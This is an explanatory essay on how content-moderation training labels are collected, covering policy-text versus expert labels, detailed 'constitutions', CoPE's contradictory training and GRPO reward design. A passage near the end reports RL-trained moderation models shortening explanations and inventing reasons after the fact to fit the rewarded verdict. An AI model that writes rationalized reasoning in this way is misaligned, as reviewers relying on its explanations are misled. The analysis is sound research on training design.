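Another way to get consistent text labels is to write a policy so detailed that little remains to interpret. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco's AI security group does this. The group labels conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. For each category of harm, it keeps a "constitution", a document with required elements, an order for checking them, rulings on edge cases and worked examples. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long and allows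 a model to flag a conversation only if it finds a real target, hostile personal intent, and threatening, coordinated or sustained behavior. Each conversation gets two labels, one for whether someone tried to cause harm and one for whether harmful material appeared.

To write a constitution, the team merges the category's public description, the human reviewers' workbook of edge-case rulings, and the prompt its software already used. When these sources contradict each other, for example on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance is harassment, the team debates the question and writes down a ruling. This moves some of the reviewers' accumulated practice into the text. Next, models from different companies label real conversations using the constitution. An AI tool traces their disagreements to particular sections and drafts changes, which a person accepts, edits or rejects.

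The paper's headline claim is that constitutions reduce inconsistency between models by up to 57 times compared with paragraph-long definitions. To measure this, Berlin and Swanda took 1,200 conversations per category from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, oversampling suspicious ones and then reweighting the results to match normal traffic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and five other models labeled every conversation under both kinds of definition, and the researchers counted how often each of the five disagreed with Opus. The 57-fold reduction is for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini on harassing intent, where it disagreed with Opus on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 under the paragraph and 0.4 under the constitution. The median reduction across all 30 comparisons in the paper is about fivefold. The smallest is about 1.5 times, between Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hateful content.

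A count of disagreements per 1,000 conversations, like any raw agreement rate, can look good simply because violations are rare. A stricter definition can lower the count just because models flag fewer conversations. Under the harassment constitution, models are supposed to flag a conversation only when every element is unambiguously present, and in some of the data as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment by that definition. F1 or kappa on the flagged conversations would have distinguished better agreement from less flagging.

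The comparison with people is easier to interpret. Four annotators from the company's labeling operation and a panel of models read the same constitutions and labeled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of prompts for testing AI safety. On non-violent crime, three of the annotators disagreed on 301 conversations per 1,000, while three leading models disagreed on 84. On harassment, the rates were close, at 43 for the annotators and 38 for the models. Some of the annotators' errors plainly contradicted the text. The crime constitution lists piracy, but three of the four annotators didn't flag a user's request for how to download a copyrighted movie for free, and the same happened in about 100 similar cases. A platform that wants literal labels therefore has some reason to prefer models to annotators for routine work. The study didn't include policy experts with the discretion to depart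 from the document.

Consistent labels can still miss what the category was meant to catch. The first harassment constitution, from February 2025, excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench it rarely flagged anything wrongly but missed 65% of the harassment. Of the 26 requests it missed, 17 were for invented defamatory material about named politicians, and all four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. After several rounds of patches, version 1.5 still missed 48%. The researchers sided with the annotators here, but with the document in the case of the pirated movies. Both decisions seem reasonable, but they depend on what the policy's owners want the category to cover, and measuring agreement can't establish that.

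Legal interpretation offers two more ways to narrow a rule's possible readings. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues borrowed the practice of rewriting unclear rules, as agencies and legislatures do, and of telling readers which conventions to follow, as courts do. They worked with 56 principles adapted from the rules that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked whether a chatbot's answers complied. They measured disagreement with entropy:

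D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of readers who find that the answer complies. D is 0 if they are unanimous and 1 if they split evenly. Among 12 readers, D is about 0.41 with one dissenter and about 0.92 with four.

On 20 of the 56 principles, at least one of five models disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations tested. For the five most disputed principles, the researchers gave the models one of 12 reading conventions, such as reading narrowly or reading broadly. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no convention, although not every convention reduced it for every principle. Without a convention, all five models leaned toward broad readings on average. Putting a policy in the prompt may therefore not be enough to make a model read it literally, so a platform collecting text labels should ask for a literal reading and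 check that it gets one.

In the rewriting experiment, one model played all 12 readers by following each convention in turn, while another proposed new wordings. In one version, He and colleagues trained the second model with GRPO, using a reward that combined agreement among the readers with closeness to the original wording. Small edits removed most of the disagreement on 5,000 held-out conversations. One principle required that a response "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The best rewrite required only that a response not "promote or condone" them, which lowered the average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027.

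Readers agree more about the rewritten rule partly because it requires less. They can disagree about whether a soup recipe opposes torture, but it clearly doesn't condone it. Most people who compared the two wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, yet the new one no longer requires the chatbot to speak out against torture, which the rule-maker may have wanted. He et al. acknowledge that better consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent. Rewriting a content policy can cause the same problem. If the medicines rule became "remove posts that name a prescription medicine", readers would rarely disagree about how to apply it, but the platform would remove news reports, medical advice and the hospital's appeal, and would still miss the coded offer.

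### What agreement cannot show

Chakrabarti and colleagues want policies on which independent readers would reach the same verdict without conferring, and at one point they describe their 0.9 threshold as agreement among humans. But their procedure applies the threshold to the verdicts of one GPT-4-based tool under two wordings, and the tool can misread both in the same way. Melatonin, for example, generally needs a prescription in Britain but not in the United States. If the tool applies American law each time it labels a British post offering melatonin, both labels will be "keep" and nobody will review them, although a careful British reader would say the rule covers the post.

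Berlin and Swanda use several models from different companies, which gives some protection because models from one family tend to share biases. But models from different companies may also make the same mistake. The experts in OpenAI's procedure can catch a misreading that every model shares, because they label their posts independently of the model. Their set is small, though, so a rare kind of post may never appear in it.

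In CoPE's data, human labellers used "expert discretion" after the last automated round to reconcile edge cases and resolve ambiguities. The resulting labels are still text labels if the labellers chose the more faithful of two readings, but they are expert labels stored as text labels if the labellers asked what the policy ought to achieve. The final dataset consists of policies, posts and verdicts, so it doesn't show which kind of judgment produced a given label. The affected posts may be few, but they are the borderline ones. A platform could avoid the problem by marking each label that a person decided and recording the line of the policy that person relied on.

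Berlin and Swanda found a similar limit with much longer documents. Three leading models still produced 191 disagreements under the constitutions. In most of the sample that the researchers checked by hand, the models had cited different provisions, all of them real. In more than 20 of the 191, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational use. A person could reach a verdict only by first deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document didn't specify. The researchers had tried to set this with a "conservatism" level for each category, but models given the same level still resolved the same cases differently.

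CoPE's developers avoided much of this difficulty by excluding any criterion that would require a reader to judge whether a claim is true or infer what the author intended. This is sensible for training data, since a tool given only the post can't check either one. But applying real policies often depends on intent, as with the exception the Oversight Board requested for posts condemning child abuse, or the Reddit comment "I'm a real woman". The data therefore lack the kind of cases where experts most often have something to add to the policy text.

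The 0.9 threshold filters out more. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that highly subjective categories may not reach it, and suggest that this could be useful because it forces a platform to spell out its criteria. That argument works well for a rule the platform can make more precise, but less well for one like Meta's on "death to" slogans, for which the Oversight Board thought no universal wording was possible. A platform with such a rule either leaves it out of the training set or accepts labels on which careful readers will keep disagreeing. If it leaves the rule out, a test set built by the same method will also omit it, and the model can score very well without judging any of those posts.

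## Collecting labels from expert decisions

Some rules require judgment that can't be written into the policy. The Oversight Board thought this was true of Meta's rule on "death to" slogans. For such rules, a platform has to get its labels from the people who make the judgment. It can take them from its log of past decisions, or it can choose posts and ask several experts to review them. The log is large and already paid for. New reviews are slow and expensive, but they let the platform control what the experts see, which rules they apply and what they record.

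### What a decision log leaves out

Logged decisions often differ from what moderators decide when they look at the same content again. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) report figures from two studies in which Reddit moderators labeled old comments from large discussion forums. The labels differed from what had happened to the comment in 28% of cases in the smaller study (246 labels on 134 comments) and 26% in the larger one (1,020 labels on 798 comments).

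Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Two moderators labeling the same comment disagreed 13% of the time in the smaller study and 23% in the larger. If a logged decision were just another moderator's opinion, a fresh label would differ from the log about as often as from another fresh label. That was roughly true in the larger study. In the smaller one, fresh labels differed from the log about twice as often as from each other, so something besides differences of opinion had probably affected the log. Both studies compared volunteer moderators with each other and with past outcomes, and neither included a text label.

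Missing context is one likely cause of mistaken decisions. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a case from January 2025, when an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem about political apathy as eight images of text. The second image contained slurs for gay men and trans women. Meta's software sent only that image to a reviewer, who removed it as hateful conduct, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta's policy experts reversed the decision after looking at all eight images, because the poem used the slurs to condemn prejudice. The log now contains two "remove" decisions by people who saw one image. If a platform attached that label to the whole post, a model trained on it would learn that the poem is hateful.

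The policy experts also had more freedom than the reviewers. Meta lets frontline reviewers consider a user's intent only when it is "clear on the face of the content", and gave the example of a user who writes "I denounce the use of" the slur. The experts could draw on what they knew of Argentine politics. Their reversal therefore came from both extra information and extra discretion, and the two verdicts don't show how much each contributed. In June 2026 Meta was still assessing whether it could show reviewers every image, which the Board admits could slow reviews.

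Old decisions may also follow old rules. In 2017 Facebook (now Meta) wrote internal guidance that let users discuss the prison conditions of people it had designated as dangerous, partly because of concern about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, whom Turkey has imprisoned since 1999. According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, the company failed to carry this guidance over when it changed review systems in 2018. Two moderators removed a post about Öcalan's solitary confinement in 2021, and the company rediscovered the exception only while preparing to defend the removal. It could not work out how many other posts it had wrongly removed in those three years. Sorting the decision log by policy date wouldn't find them, because the company had never repealed the exception and the reviewers just didn't have access to it.

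Other exceptions last only days. Journalists obtained internal documents showing that for 12 days in August 2021 Meta let "government figures" call the Taliban the official government of Afghanistan without risking penalties. The correct label for the same statement could have been different two weeks later.

The Board asked Facebook to remove errors caused by the lost guidance from its classifiers' training data where necessary. Facebook (2021) declined, explaining that moderators work through a series of guiding questions and that their answers help train its automated systems. The lost exception belonged to a separate set of details and examples, so Facebook said the exception had produced no training data directly. This defense is weak because a moderator who doesn't know the exception may answer that a post supports a dangerous person, and that answer becomes training data. Facebook's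 account also suggests that a model trained this way would learn a policy's main questions better than its exceptions, since nobody recorded when a moderator had relied on an exception.

Meta's logs often lack reasons. When two Urdu-speaking reviewers removed the news report about the Taliban and girls' schools, they only had to record the category of violation, "praise". Meta later told the Oversight Board that it could not explain why both had missed the exception for reporting. They may have overlooked it or thought a positive report didn't qualify. Their mistake was partly excusable because the internal guidance defined praise as anything that "makes people think more positively about" a group and didn't define reporting. Both reviewers were probably following the same bad instruction, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the label was right than two matching labels would normally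 be.

### How posts get into the log

A log of reviewers' decisions covers only the posts that reached a reviewer. The Taliban report reached one because a Facebook user began a complaint about it but didn't finish, which triggered a classifier. In the Argentine case, the poem's fourth image contained one of the same slurs, but Meta's software didn't flag it and no reviewer received it. If a platform counts every post still online as a "keep", it gives that image a "keep" label even though no reviewer judged it.

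Which wrongful removals get corrected depends partly on which ones reviewers check. After its removal, the Taliban report joined a queue for possible wrongful removals, where software ranks posts by topic, expected audience, the account that posted them and the chance of error. In mid-2022, fewer than 50 reviewers could handle that queue in Urdu, and none of them got to the report. Reversed decisions in such a log will therefore come disproportionately from prominent posts in languages with many reviewers, and a removal that was never reversed may never have been checked.

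*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model used by Google's search advertising team to detect ads that become offensive next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. The team drew examples both from ads that users had seen and from ads that existing filters had rejected, so that the model would also learn from the offensive ads Google was already catching.

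Reviewing quickly adds errors that are hard to detect afterward. Kumar and colleagues found that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they see is harmless. A hurried "keep" may mean that the reviewer chose to allow the post, or that she didn't notice the problem. Appeals don't always provide an independent check. The Board has asked Meta to stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions, and the company was still assessing that request in June 2026.

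A log is therefore more useful for finding posts that need expert review than for supplying final labels. Good candidates include posts on which an escalation team overruled a frontline reviewer and near-identical posts that received different verdicts.

### What fresh expert labels cost

In the Meta workflow that Liu and colleagues describe, policy makers label a few hundred examples, and expert reviewers train for a couple of months before they start work. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. Those labels often need several rounds of review, feedback and correction, and each round adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much in human labeling.

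If a platform wants 3,000 labels and its reviewers produce 300 a week, labeling takes ten weeks. Two months of training and two three-week correction rounds bring the total to nearly six months. The policy may change in that time. Meta, for example, revised its exceptions for slurs in January 2025 so that they apply only when the user's intent is clear. Labels finished the month before would have needed rechecking.

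The correction rounds also change what the labels mean, because reviewers learn to match the policy makers and their labels come to reflect one standard rather than many independent judgments. If the policy makers labeled their examples by the letter of the policy, reviewers will learn to stop making unwritten exceptions, whereas if they considered its purpose, every reviewer will learn the policy makers' own exceptions. Liu and colleagues call the result ground truth without saying which of these happened, so their "expert" labels may be closer to text labels than the name suggests.

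Expert time is scarce, so it matters which posts the experts label. A few hundred labels were enough when Liu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, and Google reports a similar reduction in the labels needed with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Google's search for confusable ads

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a form of active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label. Krause and Chang work on unsafe ads at Google and use clickbait as their running example.

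A general language model first labels a large collection of ads using a definition of clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, and the untrained model misses many of those. Software then groups similar ads, separately for those labeled clickbait and those labeled harmless. Where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless group, the model's labels may be unreliable. In each overlap, the software finds the most similar pairs of ads with different labels and sends them to human experts. If the experts don't have time for every pair, the software prioritizes those that represent more of the collection.

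The team randomly splits the experts' labels in two. It uses one half to measure how closely the experts agree with each other and how closely the model agrees with them, and the other half to fine-tune the model. The fine-tuned model then labels the ads again, and the cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang tested this on a simpler and a harder task, with two small Gemini models of 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For comparison, they trained both models on about 100,000 crowd-worker labels per task. The expert method used roughly 250 training examples on the harder task and 400 to 450 on the simpler one. The figures below are Cohen's kappa.

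| Agreement measured | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8B model trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25B model trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.56 | 0.38 |

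The larger model improved by 55% to 65% when trained on a few hundred examples instead of 100,000. The smaller model did about equally well with either set. Every model's agreement with the experts leveled off below the experts' agreement with each other, after six rounds on the simpler task and five on the harder one. Even the best model agreed with the experts about as well as the crowd workers did. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which the post gives no kappas.

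The headline numbers understate the experts' work, because the experts also labeled about 250 evaluation ads for the simpler task and 150 for the harder one, and they worked in pairs. For the simpler task, two verdicts on each of 400 training ads and 250 evaluation ads come to about 1,300 expert judgments, which is still a tiny fraction of 100,000.

The reason the expert labels worked better is less clear, because the two training sets differed in more than who labeled them. Only the experts' ads were selected for being confusable, and about 40% of them were violations, compared with about 5% of the crowd workers' ads. A fair test of expertise would have had crowd workers label the same few hundred ads as the experts. The test ads were also selected the same way as the experts' training ads, which probably favored the models trained on those ads. Because all the test ads were hard cases,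 the kappas don't measure how well the models would do on ordinary traffic.

The study's main limitation is that it compares experts with crowd workers, not with the written policy. Nobody recorded which verdict a literal reading of the policy would have given each ad. The crowd workers' low agreement with the experts could mean that the experts applied unwritten exceptions, or that they read the definition more carefully. In the second case, accurate labels based on the policy's text would have produced the same improvement. The results support paying for careful labels on well-chosen posts, but they don't show whether those labels should follow the text or the experts' sense of its purpose.

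Krause and Chang add that, in their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa with each other exceeds 0.8. The threshold isn't exact, since their harder task improved with a kappa of 0.78. Still, many moderation teams may be well below it. In the larger of the two Reddit studies, the moderators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.46.

The method would probably send the experts only one of the invented platform's two difficult posts. The general model would label the hospital's appeal for insulin "remove" but a similar appeal for bandages "keep", although the two posts differ only in what the hospital needs. They could well be paired and sent to the experts, who would then see the insulin appeal that Binocular Labeling misses. The coded offer, "new batch in, same as last time, message me", would probably resemble posts from bakeries and soap makers, all of them labeled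 "keep". The software would then have no similar post labeled "remove" to pair it with, so the experts would never see it unless the software also compared the accounts' histories.

### Several experts on one post

A single expert's verdict is a risky standard for borderline content. Kumar and colleagues built a large model to rate ads and compared it with subject-matter experts on difficult examples. When the model and an expert disagreed, a panel of policy experts decided between them, and it sided with the model more often. The paper doesn't give the number of cases or say whether the panel knew which verdict was the model's, so the result is weak evidence that the model judges better than people. It is better evidence that experts on the same subject can disagree, so a platform should ask more than one.

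Combining reviewers' verdicts can discard the expert judgment the platform is trying to collect. Kumar and colleagues settled conflicts between ordinary raters by majority vote and kept labels only from raters who scored well on a "golden set" of unambiguous examples. Both steps remove careless errors. But scores on plain cases can't show who judges borderline cases well, because a literal reader and an expert give the same answer on plain cases. And if two of three raters read the medicines rule literally while the third knows about the hospital exception, a majority vote removes the exception from the labels. Kumar and colleagues also had a specialist team recheck labels that looked wrong, such as those on ads that a rater had marked offensive but an early model had classified as harmless with high confidence. This check helps only when a model's prediction already differs from the label.

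Koshy and colleagues designed Venire to choose which posts a panel of moderators should review. A model learns from a community's moderation log how each moderator tends to decide, then recommends a panel when it predicts that they will disagree. In the stricter of two designs shown to moderators, a set number of them vote, and nobody sees the others' votes until after voting. Hiding the votes is worth copying when collecting labels, because an expert who has seen a senior colleague's decision is no longer giving an independent one.

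In a simulation on a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, where crowd workers applied a real rule from the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, 60% of cases had to go to a panel for a similar result. Those workers weren't moderators, so a platform can't assume its own experts would disagree on the same share of posts.

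Venire and Google's method both pick posts that a model predicts will be difficult. This works well for finding disagreements, but it overstates how common they are because the sample has a much higher share of hard cases than normal traffic. A platform should record how it chose each post and have experts label a random sample as well. The random sample is also its best chance of finding posts like the coded offer, which the model rates as ordinary.

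### What to record with each label

If the platform keeps only the expert's verdict, it will have the same trouble later that Meta had with the Taliban report. For each post, the expert should record four things besides the verdict: the rule she applied, the context she saw, whether the text alone would give the same verdict, and the reason if it would not. For the hospital's appeal, the record might look like this:

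| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expert verdict | keep |
| Rule cited | "remove posts that offer or ask for prescription medicines", in the version current on the day of review |
| Context seen | the whole post, the account's profile, which identifies it as a hospital, and news of an insulin shortage |
| Would the text alone give the same verdict? | no, the text says remove |
| Reason for the difference | the rule exists to stop unsafe dealing, and a hospital can check and store donated insulin properly |

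From this post and its verdict alone, a model or a later reader could wrongly conclude that insulin doesn't count as a prescription medicine, that hospitals may post anything, or that anyone may ask for medicine as long as no one pays for it. The reason for the verdict rules out most of these conclusions. It also gives the policy team a draft of the missing exception and lets an auditor reconsider the label if the hospital turns out to be fake.

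A stated reason can still be too broad, as Meta's was for the child-bride make-up video. Asking the expert for a similar post on which she would make the opposite decision can reveal this. For the insulin appeal, she might say she would remove the same words from a private account, because nobody could check how that person stored the drug.

A second expert might cite the same purpose but remove the hospital's post, because insulin spoils without refrigeration and the hospital can't know how donors stored it. The platform should keep both records instead of averaging them into one label, because they show that the experts agree about the rule's purpose and disagree about a fact. The experts could settle that by asking the hospital how it tests donations. If the second expert had instead removed the post because he thought the rule should have no exceptions, more facts wouldn't resolve the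 disagreement.

The coded offer needs a different entry because the expert removed it based on the account's history of sales. The context field should list exactly what she saw, so that anyone who trains a model on the label can give the model the same information. Without that information, training rewards the model for guessing.

The extra questions need not take much time. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the text and expert labels differed on 20. An expert would answer a yes-or-no question about the text for every post but would have to write a reason for only those 20. Her answers also give each post both a text label and an expert label, although the two are not fully independent when they come from one person. An expert who has already decided to keep the hospital's appeal may persuade herself that the rule allows it. The platform can reduce this risk by asking for the text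 label first, or by getting it from someone else who sees only the policy and the post. If that person's text label differs from the expert's, one of them has misread the rule or the rule is unclear, and the platform should find out which before it trains on either label.

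## Training a moderator on each kind of label

A model trained on labels based on the policy text can score well without using the policy. If every hate speech example comes with the same rule, the model can learn what hateful posts usually look like and ignore the rule, and nobody will notice until the platform changes the rule's wording. Expert labels may instead contradict the policy in the prompt, and training then rewards the model for any reasoning that reaches the label.

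### Opposite labels for the same post

Chakrabarti and colleagues built CoPE's training data so that a model that ignored the policy would fail. In their method, Contradictory Example Training, each example consists of a policy, a post and the correct label for that post under that policy. The same post appears many times, under policies that require different labels.

The team started with one "seed" policy of moderate strictness for each of seven subjects and removed its ambiguities through Binocular Labeling. They then wrote four more versions of each seed, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing banned categories and exceptions, and phrased each version differently. For some subjects, they also made three to five small variants of each of the five versions. For example, a variant might remove one group from a hate speech policy's list of protected groups and change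 nothing else. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies per seed, each with its own set of labels for the same posts.

The invented platform's medicines rule could be the seed for a set like this:

| Policy | Seller's advertisement for sleeping pills | Hospital's appeal for insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Remove posts that sell opioids | keep | keep |
| Remove posts that sell prescription medicines | remove | keep |
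| Remove posts that offer or ask for prescription medicines (seed) | remove | remove |
| Remove posts that offer or ask for any medicine | remove | remove |
| Remove posts that mention any medicine | remove | remove |

A model that looks only at the hospital's appeal can't do well on these five examples. Its best strategy is to give "remove" a probability of 0.6 every time. Supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model by −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label, so the average penalty would be:

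−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97

Guessing by coin flip would give a penalty of 1, so knowing only the post is almost no help here. A model that reads the policy can bring the penalty close to 0, and training pushes the model in that direction.

A model could still use a subtler shortcut, removing more posts when the policy sounds stricter overall. That would work fairly well on the table above. The small variants block this shortcut because deleting one line can reverse a verdict without changing how strict the policy sounds. CoPE's developers made small variants for only some subjects, so the model may rely less on individual lines in policies on other subjects.

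The method also depends on clear policies. A model can often apply a rule like "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" correctly from a general sense of what people consider offensive, but if the rule has an unusual list of protected groups, the model has to check the list. This is why Chakrabarti and colleagues worked so hard to remove ambiguity before training.

CoPE's developers say the policies used in training need to be clear and to contradict one another, but don't need to be wise. They intended the contradictions to keep CoPE from absorbing any consistent set of values. Given the medicines rule, a model trained this way should therefore remove the hospital's appeal, but keep it once someone adds "except appeals by hospitals" to the rule, without any retraining. This suits a platform that wants its policy applied literally, but a platform whose experts rely on unwritten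 exceptions would have to write each one down first. CoPE outputs only a 1 or 0, with no reasons, so an operator who sees a surprising verdict has to work out which line of the policy caused it.

### CoPE's scores

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They tested it on posts and policy variants kept out of the training data, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ethos, in the second row, is a public hate speech benchmark that other researchers built.

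| Test | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 97% | 78% | 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 91% | 78% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% | 64% | 89% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 95% | 72% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 84% | 93% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 100% | 17% | 30% |

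CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model, on every row, which is impressive for a model that can run on a single graphics card. But its two lead authors sell the system, their team built the internal tests with the same labeling method as the training data, and GPT-4o is now an old baseline. On Ethos, CoPE and GPT-4o tied, and two safety models with fixed categories came within two points of them. Those two models can't adapt to a new policy, so the Ethos results are weak evidence of whether CoPE follows unusual policies.

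Harassment was CoPE's weakest subject. The developers don't know whether their data were inconsistent or the subject is inherently harder. Cisco's team had trouble with harassment too, even with a definition of more than 300 lines.

*CoPE-B-A4B*, a Zentropi model card last updated in May 2026, reports the company's tests of a text-only successor to CoPE against newer models. The successor averaged an F1 of 0.81 across the seven subjects, compared with 0.80 for the original CoPE and 0.78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On hate speech, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.91, followed by the successor at 0.87 and the original CoPE at 0.81. Harassment is still a weak point at 0.72.

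The new model's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from toxic speech, where it scored 0.80 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.58. Without that subject, both average about 0.81. GPT-5.4 caught every toxic post in the test, but only 41% of the posts it flagged violated the policy. The CoPE paper defines toxicity narrowly, as incivility toward other people in the conversation, and a model that flagged rude posts in general would get similar results. If GPT-5.4 did that, contradictory training helped where it was supposed to, on a policy that uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. However, Zentropi wrote the policy and produced the reference labels with the help of language models, so the scores measure agreement with the company's own reading of "toxic".

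Comparing the new model with Gemma 4, the base model Zentropi built it from, better shows what the training added. Gemma 4 averaged an F1 of 0.76. Training improved F1 on five subjects and lowered it on drugs (from 0.81 to 0.76) and sexual content (from 0.87 to 0.81). Zentropi suggests that operators can fix the weaker results on sexual content by adjusting the policy to better match their own labeled examples. The average gain of 0.05 is useful, but the general model already had most of the ability to apply a written policy.

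There are few outside checks. ROOST, which promotes open safety tools and has tested the new model's speed, says the field lacks reliable benchmarks for safety models and that the problem is harder for models that accept any policy. Zentropi plans to publish a separate benchmark of how well models change their verdicts when the policy changes. All the scores so far measure agreement with text labels, so they don't measure how often CoPE would agree with a platform's policy experts.

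### Rewarding only the expert's verdict

Liu and colleagues trained open Qwen models on expert labels. They used GRPO on three of Meta's moderation tasks, with a few hundred labeled examples for each task and the policy in the prompt. The models wrote their reasoning before giving a verdict.

When the reward depended only on whether the final verdict matched the label, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, because nothing in the reward encouraged the model to keep writing them. Many answers became a brief or empty explanation followed by "true" or "false". Accuracy also stopped improving early.

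The remaining explanations were not very trustworthy either. Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade them for ignoring instructions and misstating facts, and checked the facts again with a specialized detector. Measured factual errors fell during training, but mainly because shorter explanations make fewer claims that could be wrong. The models increasingly wrote reasons after the fact to fit the label.

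Models that went straight into reinforcement learning wrote explanations that wandered off topic and ignored the prescribed steps. When the team first fine-tuned a model on worked examples, its explanations stayed orderly but contained more factual errors, supporting the label with plausible arguments that had no basis in the policy. These errors are more worrying for a platform that shows explanations to reviewers, because a false explanation is harder to spot when it is orderly.

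Another team at Meta found that a verdict-only reward can also hurt accuracy. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) trained models to detect ads that mislead people about the page they link to. They used about 120,000 ads, most of them labeled by a larger model, and tested on about 2,000 ads with labels that specialists had corrected. The F1 on legitimate ads was 75.3% with supervised fine-tuning and 72.4% with reinforcement learning using a verdict-only reward. The reinforcement-trained model cleared more of the legitimate ads, but only 65% of the ads it called legitimate actually were, compared with 77% for the fine-tuned model.

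Ahmed and colleagues expected mistakes in the larger model's labels to affect reinforcement learning in particular. That could help explain why Liu and colleagues, who used far fewer but more carefully made labels, found reinforcement learning so efficient. But the two teams used different tasks, and neither tested the effect of label quality on its own.

### When the label contradicts the policy

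A training program may be unable to distinguish a wrong label from an expert's justified exception, because in both cases the verdict doesn't follow from the policy in the prompt.

Suppose the platform puts its medicines rule in the prompt, followed by the hospital's appeal for insulin. The text label is "remove", but the platform rewards the expert label, "keep". The model samples eight answers. Seven correctly reason that the hospital is asking for a prescription medicine and answer "remove". The eighth misreads the rule as a ban on sales, notes that the hospital isn't selling anything, and answers "keep". Only this answer earns a reward of 1.

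The group's mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and its standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The advantages are:

misreading: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

each correct reading: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

GRPO applies the advantage to the whole answer, including the reasoning. The update therefore makes the model more likely to say that the rule covers only sales, and less likely to read it correctly. The model may then allow later posts that ask strangers for free opioids. If the platform had rewarded the text label, the signs of the advantages would be reversed, and the misreading would get an advantage of −2.65.

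The model could also reach "keep" for the expert's reason, by citing the rule's purpose. A verdict-only reward would score this answer the same as the misreading. If each appeared once among the eight, both would get an advantage of +1.73. Over many updates, the one that became more common would mostly be the one the model produced more often at first. A model instructed to apply its policy probably doesn't argue from unstated purposes very often.

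When all eight answers follow the policy's text, as in the earlier example of eight removals, the model learns nothing from the post. So the more accurately a model applies the policy, the less it learns from an expert label that contradicts the policy. It learns from such a label only when an occasional answer departs from the text, for good reasons or bad.

Sampling more answers makes such departures easier to find. If the model answers "keep" 2% of the time, the chance of at least one "keep" is about 15% with eight samples and 73% with 64. Liu and colleagues found that more samples helped. On one task, the score rose from 0.17 with eight samples to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. They attribute the improvement to more reliable comparisons between answers, but didn't examine the kinds of reasoning in the extra samples. For a post like the hospital's, a larger group of samples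 would also catch more of the rare misreadings.

Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more consistently among answers it could already give. On another task, a single answer was right 72% of the time before reinforcement learning and 82% after. When they sampled 32 answers per post, at least half were right on 77% of posts before and 83% after. This kind of training can't teach a model an unwritten exception that it never generates.

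Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because it raises the probability of the correct label whether or not the model would have produced it. It also corrects the model most strongly where the model is most confidently wrong. If the correct label is "keep" and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 6.6, compared with about 0.01 at a probability of 99%. A fine-tuned model can therefore learn that hospital appeals stay up, but if the examples contain only verdicts, it still has to infer what the exception covers.

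These calculations suggest a partial explanation for the invented reasons that Liu and colleagues saw, though this is an inference because they didn't record text labels. If some of their expert labels rested on unwritten intent and came without a stated reason, no truthful reading of the policy would have led to those labels, and the reward would have favored false readings that did. This can't be the whole explanation. The reasoning would probably have become shorter with any labels, because nothing rewarded length, and Meta's policy teams trained the reviewers to a common standard that may have been close to the text. A team with posts labelled both ways could test the idea by checking whether invented reasons are more common where the two labels differ.

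### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to reward more than the verdict:

R = ¼ R(verdict) + ¼ R(format) + ¼ R(length) + ¼ R(rubric)

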